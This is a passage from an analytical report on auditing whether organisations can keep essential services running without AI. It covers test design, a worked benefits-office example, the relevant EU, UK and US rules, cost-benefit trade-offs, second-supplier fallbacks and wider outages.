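2. Map the AI. The organisation lists every AI system it uses and every process that relies on one. Shelby warns that such lists are often incomplete, because AI can arrive inside a purchased product or a team can add it without telling anyone. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises buyers to make suppliers disclose the AI in their products. It also suggests agreeing on when the buyer can switch AI features off. A buyer without that right might be unable to run the test at all.

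3. Choose the sites and dates at random. Suppose an agency has 40 offices, five of which would fail. If the auditor tests ten, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the five is among them. Testing 20 raises the chance to 98%.

4. Remove the AI and check that it has gone. Technicians block AI websites, turn off AI features in other software and record attempts to use them.

5. Measure volume, errors, delay and staffing. Reviewers check a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones staff made during the test. Planted errors can add a d-prime score. The auditor also records overtime and any staff borrowed from other departments, because a fallback that needs both may not last.

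6. Run long enough for backlog and fatigue to appear. Staff can make up for a missing tool for a day by skipping breaks and training. The test should continue until daily output stops falling or the planned period ends.

7. Retest. The organisation repairs what failed and repeats the test under the same conditions. It should also test again after cutting staff or giving the AI more of the work.

It is hard to check that staff have stopped using AI. One of the 11 volunteers in South Korea broke the rules, although all of them had agreed to go without AI and would be paid at the end. An employee with 50 cases waiting and ChatGPT on her phone has a stronger reason to cheat. Technicians cannot block a personal phone's own connection, so the auditor should ask staff privately afterwards whether they used AI and promise not to punish anyone who admits it. Admissions also show where the manual method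 is too slow.

The AI's earlier work can also remain in use after the system is switched off. Frimpong points out that organisations often store an AI system's scores and categories in their records as if they were facts. Staff might spend the first morning of a test working through a queue the AI sorted overnight. The auditor can hide those scores or run the test until staff have used them up.

An AI-off test also starts with somebody removing the AI, so it does not show whether anyone would notice that the AI had gone wrong. Shelby describes a model that assesses loan applications as a bank moves into a new group of customers. The model still processes every application on time, but its assessments gradually become less accurate. Every measure of whether the system is running looks normal, so nobody starts the fallback.

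Staff's ability to recognise a faulty AI system and switch it off needs a separate test. Organisers could feed faulty results into a training copy of the system and time how long staff take to notice, and how long someone with authority then takes to switch the AI off. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, which would spare a junior employee from arguing with a manager about whether the problem is serious enough.

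Before relying on the AI again, an organisation has to find out why it failed, add the decisions that staff made by hand to its records, and compare its answers with theirs. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, warns in its *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that many industrial operators do not monitor their systems well enough to find the cause of a failure. Dragos sells such monitoring, so he has an interest in saying this, but an organisation that cannot explain a failure has little basis for deciding when to switch back to the AI.

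### An office that fails the test

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 cases a day, and its 20 staff complete all of them with help from AI. Without AI, each person completes 25 a day, so the office completes 500. The agency that oversees the office has set a minimum of 60%, and the test lasts three days.

| Measure | Minimum service level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed each day | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) |
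| Cases waiting after three days | No more than 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Urgent cases completed the same day | All 100 | All 100 |
| Decisions with a serious error | No more than 4% | 6% |

The table shows that the office failed, but in a fairly safe way. Staff dealt with every urgent case and had time for 400 of the other 900. Errors in 6% of the 1,500 decisions mean that 90 cases must be redone, which brings the backlog to 1,590. If the office can complete 1,100 cases a day once the AI is back, it can clear 100 a day from the backlog and will need more than three working weeks to catch up.

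A one-day test might have given the opposite result. If staff had stayed late and completed 30 cases each, the office would have reached exactly 600 and met its volume target.

Four more trained people would bring the office up to 600 cases a day. If one in ten is usually absent, it needs 27 people instead of 24. The office could also keep a simple program that approves 100 straightforward cases a day by fixed rules. Neither change would reduce the error rate, so staff also need practice on the kinds of case they got wrong. The agency might decide instead that 50% is enough for three days. That could be sensible, but the agency should announce the decision and its reasons before the retest, or it would look as if it had lowered the pass mark to suit the result.

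### What the law requires

Perez argues that no existing law on business continuity or AI requires hospitals, banks or utilities to keep essential services running while AI is unavailable. The table lists the rules and guidance that come closest.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stop it safely | How the service continues afterwards |
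| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must be robust, which "may" include backup plans | Whether the backup works without AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Users of a high-risk system must monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk | Whether they could cope without it |
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms must keep disruption to important services within a set limit in severe but plausible scenarios | Whether the fallback can be another AI |
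| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms must test their systems and manage risks from technology suppliers | Whether the fallback can be another AI |
| CISA's guidance | Industrial operators should be able to return to manual control or traditional automation | Everything, since it is voluntary |

The AI Act requires a hospital to suspend an AI system that seems dangerous, but does not require the hospital to be able to work without it. A hospital with no other way to sort its emergency patients would have a strong reason to conclude that the danger was not serious enough to suspend the system. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, which two language models had classified, and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. The figure does not show how often dependence was the reason. EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk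 systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

Shelby, unlike Perez, thinks financial firms already have a duty to prepare. The British and EU rules have applied in full since 2025, and they cover AI like any other technology. A British bank that could not keep disruption within its limit if its AI supplier failed would therefore already fall short of its regulator's requirements.

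Neither Perez nor Shelby identifies a law that requires a service to keep going without any AI, so their disagreement is narrower than it seems. The continuity rules Perez cites on this point are American and cover health data, power grids and banks. Shelby's argument is convincing for Britain, but a bank there could satisfy the rule by switching to a second AI supplier.

Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum capacity to operate without AI, such as enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or supply water. Each sector's rules would set the level. He adds that the authority that can order an AI system to stop should have a plan for working without that system. This duty is a good idea, but institutions could easily satisfy it with documents, so the law should also require them to test the capacity.

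Governments also have a reason to want these tests, since an official with the power to order AI systems shut down would need to know before an emergency which hospitals could not function afterward. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI developers to shut systems down after certain incidents. It would also have the Secretary consider requiring ways to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

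### Cost and harm

A full AI-off test delays real people's cases, 1,500 of them at the benefits office. Suppose the test leads to repairs that raise output without AI from 500 cases a day to 600. In an outage of 20 working days, the repairs would prevent 2,000 delays. If the office counts only delays, the test is worthwhile only if the chance of such an outage before the repairs go out of date is greater than 75% (1,500 ÷ 2,000), and few offices face a risk that high.

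If the agency had 40 similar offices and made the same repairs in all of them, those repairs would prevent 80,000 delays in an outage that affected every office. A test at one office would then be worthwhile if the chance of such an outage were above about 2%. Full tests therefore suit organisations with many similar sites, provided they share what they learn across those sites.

A single office could run a smaller test in which two of its 20 staff work without AI each day on a random tenth of the cases. They would complete about 50 of their 100 daily cases, so the test would delay about 150 cases over three days. It would measure speed and errors less precisely than the larger test and miss problems that appear only when everyone loses the AI together, such as a queue for the one supervisor who remembers the manual procedure. But if it led to the same repairs as the larger test, it would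 be worthwhile if the chance of a long outage were 7.5%.

Testing a doctor without AI can do worse than delay care, because the doctor might miss a growth that the AI would have marked. The hospital can instead leave the AI running but hide its results from the doctor, while a colleague monitors the results and speaks up if the doctor misses something serious. This measures the doctor's unaided performance at little risk to patients. It does not show whether the hospital's other systems depend on the AI, but technicians can check that separately on a copy of those systems.

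### A second AI supplier as the fallback

If one supplier fails, a contract with a second is often a better fallback than working by hand. The benefits office might complete nearly all its 1,000 cases with another company's model, compared with 500 by hand. Shelby recommends designing software so that a firm can replace one model with another.

The firm still has to test switching to a second model. That model may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff should run both models on last month's cases and compare the errors. They should then move live work to the second model for a day.

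A second supplier is much less useful in three situations:

- Both suppliers depend on the same company. A failure like Cloudflare's could make two unrelated AI services unreachable at once.
- Other customers switch at the same time. The second supplier may have promised room to more firms than it can serve together, as happened with ventilators in 2020.
- The organisation has a reason to distrust AI in general, such as an attack that works on many models, or a government order covers all of them.

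An important service therefore needs at least one fallback that uses no AI, which could be older software instead of people. CISA refers to "traditional automation", and Shelby suggests that a bank could keep its old rule-based program for monitoring payments. Each fallback needs its own test with the better ones switched off. Otherwise, a successful switch to the second supplier could hide that nobody can start the old program.

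### Work that nobody could take over

Some AI systems do work that people could never do fast enough. Suppose a bank's model checks a million payments a day for signs of fraud, and the bank has 100 investigators who can each check 200 a day. Together they can check 20,000, or 2% of the payments, and training cannot close a gap that large.

An audit can still test whether the service could safely run at a reduced level. The bank might run its old rule-based program, or hold only payments above a certain amount for an investigator to review. The auditor would time how long this takes to start, then test it on past payments to count the known frauds it catches and the honest customers it delays. For a chemical process, the minimum fallback might be a safe shutdown.

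Sometimes there will be no safe way to continue a service without AI or to stop it. Shelby gives the example of a firm that has replaced its monitoring program with AI and no longer has the old one. The auditor should then report that the service has no fallback, and the firm's board and regulator can decide whether to accept the risk. Writing "manual review" in the plan just to fill in the form would be worse.

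This objection will probably become more important as AI takes on more work. The best time to deal with it is before an organisation switches off the old method, because keeping an existing program or team is usually easier than rebuilding it. A regulator could require a bank or hospital to pass an AI-off test before retiring the old method.

### When everyone loses AI at once

A test at one firm takes place while AI still works everywhere else. The firm can borrow staff, send work to a partner and rely on suppliers whose systems are running normally. Lee asks what would happen if those partners and suppliers also lost AI. A hospital might pass its own test but be unable to treat patients in a wider outage because its laboratory and drug supplier had stopped working.

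Shelby points out that many firms depend on a few AI companies, but no single firm can see how many others would fail at the same time. Regulators could get a better view by collecting each firm's list of AI systems and adding up how many essential services rely on each supplier. In Britain, the Treasury can place companies under special supervision if their failure would threaten the financial system, and Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among them.

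Adding up the firms' fallback plans would help as well, because several insurers might be counting on the same agency for temporary clerks.

Switching off AI across a whole country as a test would be irresponsible, for the same reason that grid operators do not black out a country to practise restarting it. A joint test could instead switch off AI for a day in one chain of organisations, such as a hospital, its laboratory and its drug supplier. Auditors can also make an ordinary test more realistic by barring the firm from hiring temporary staff or sending work elsewhere, since that help might not be available in a general outage.
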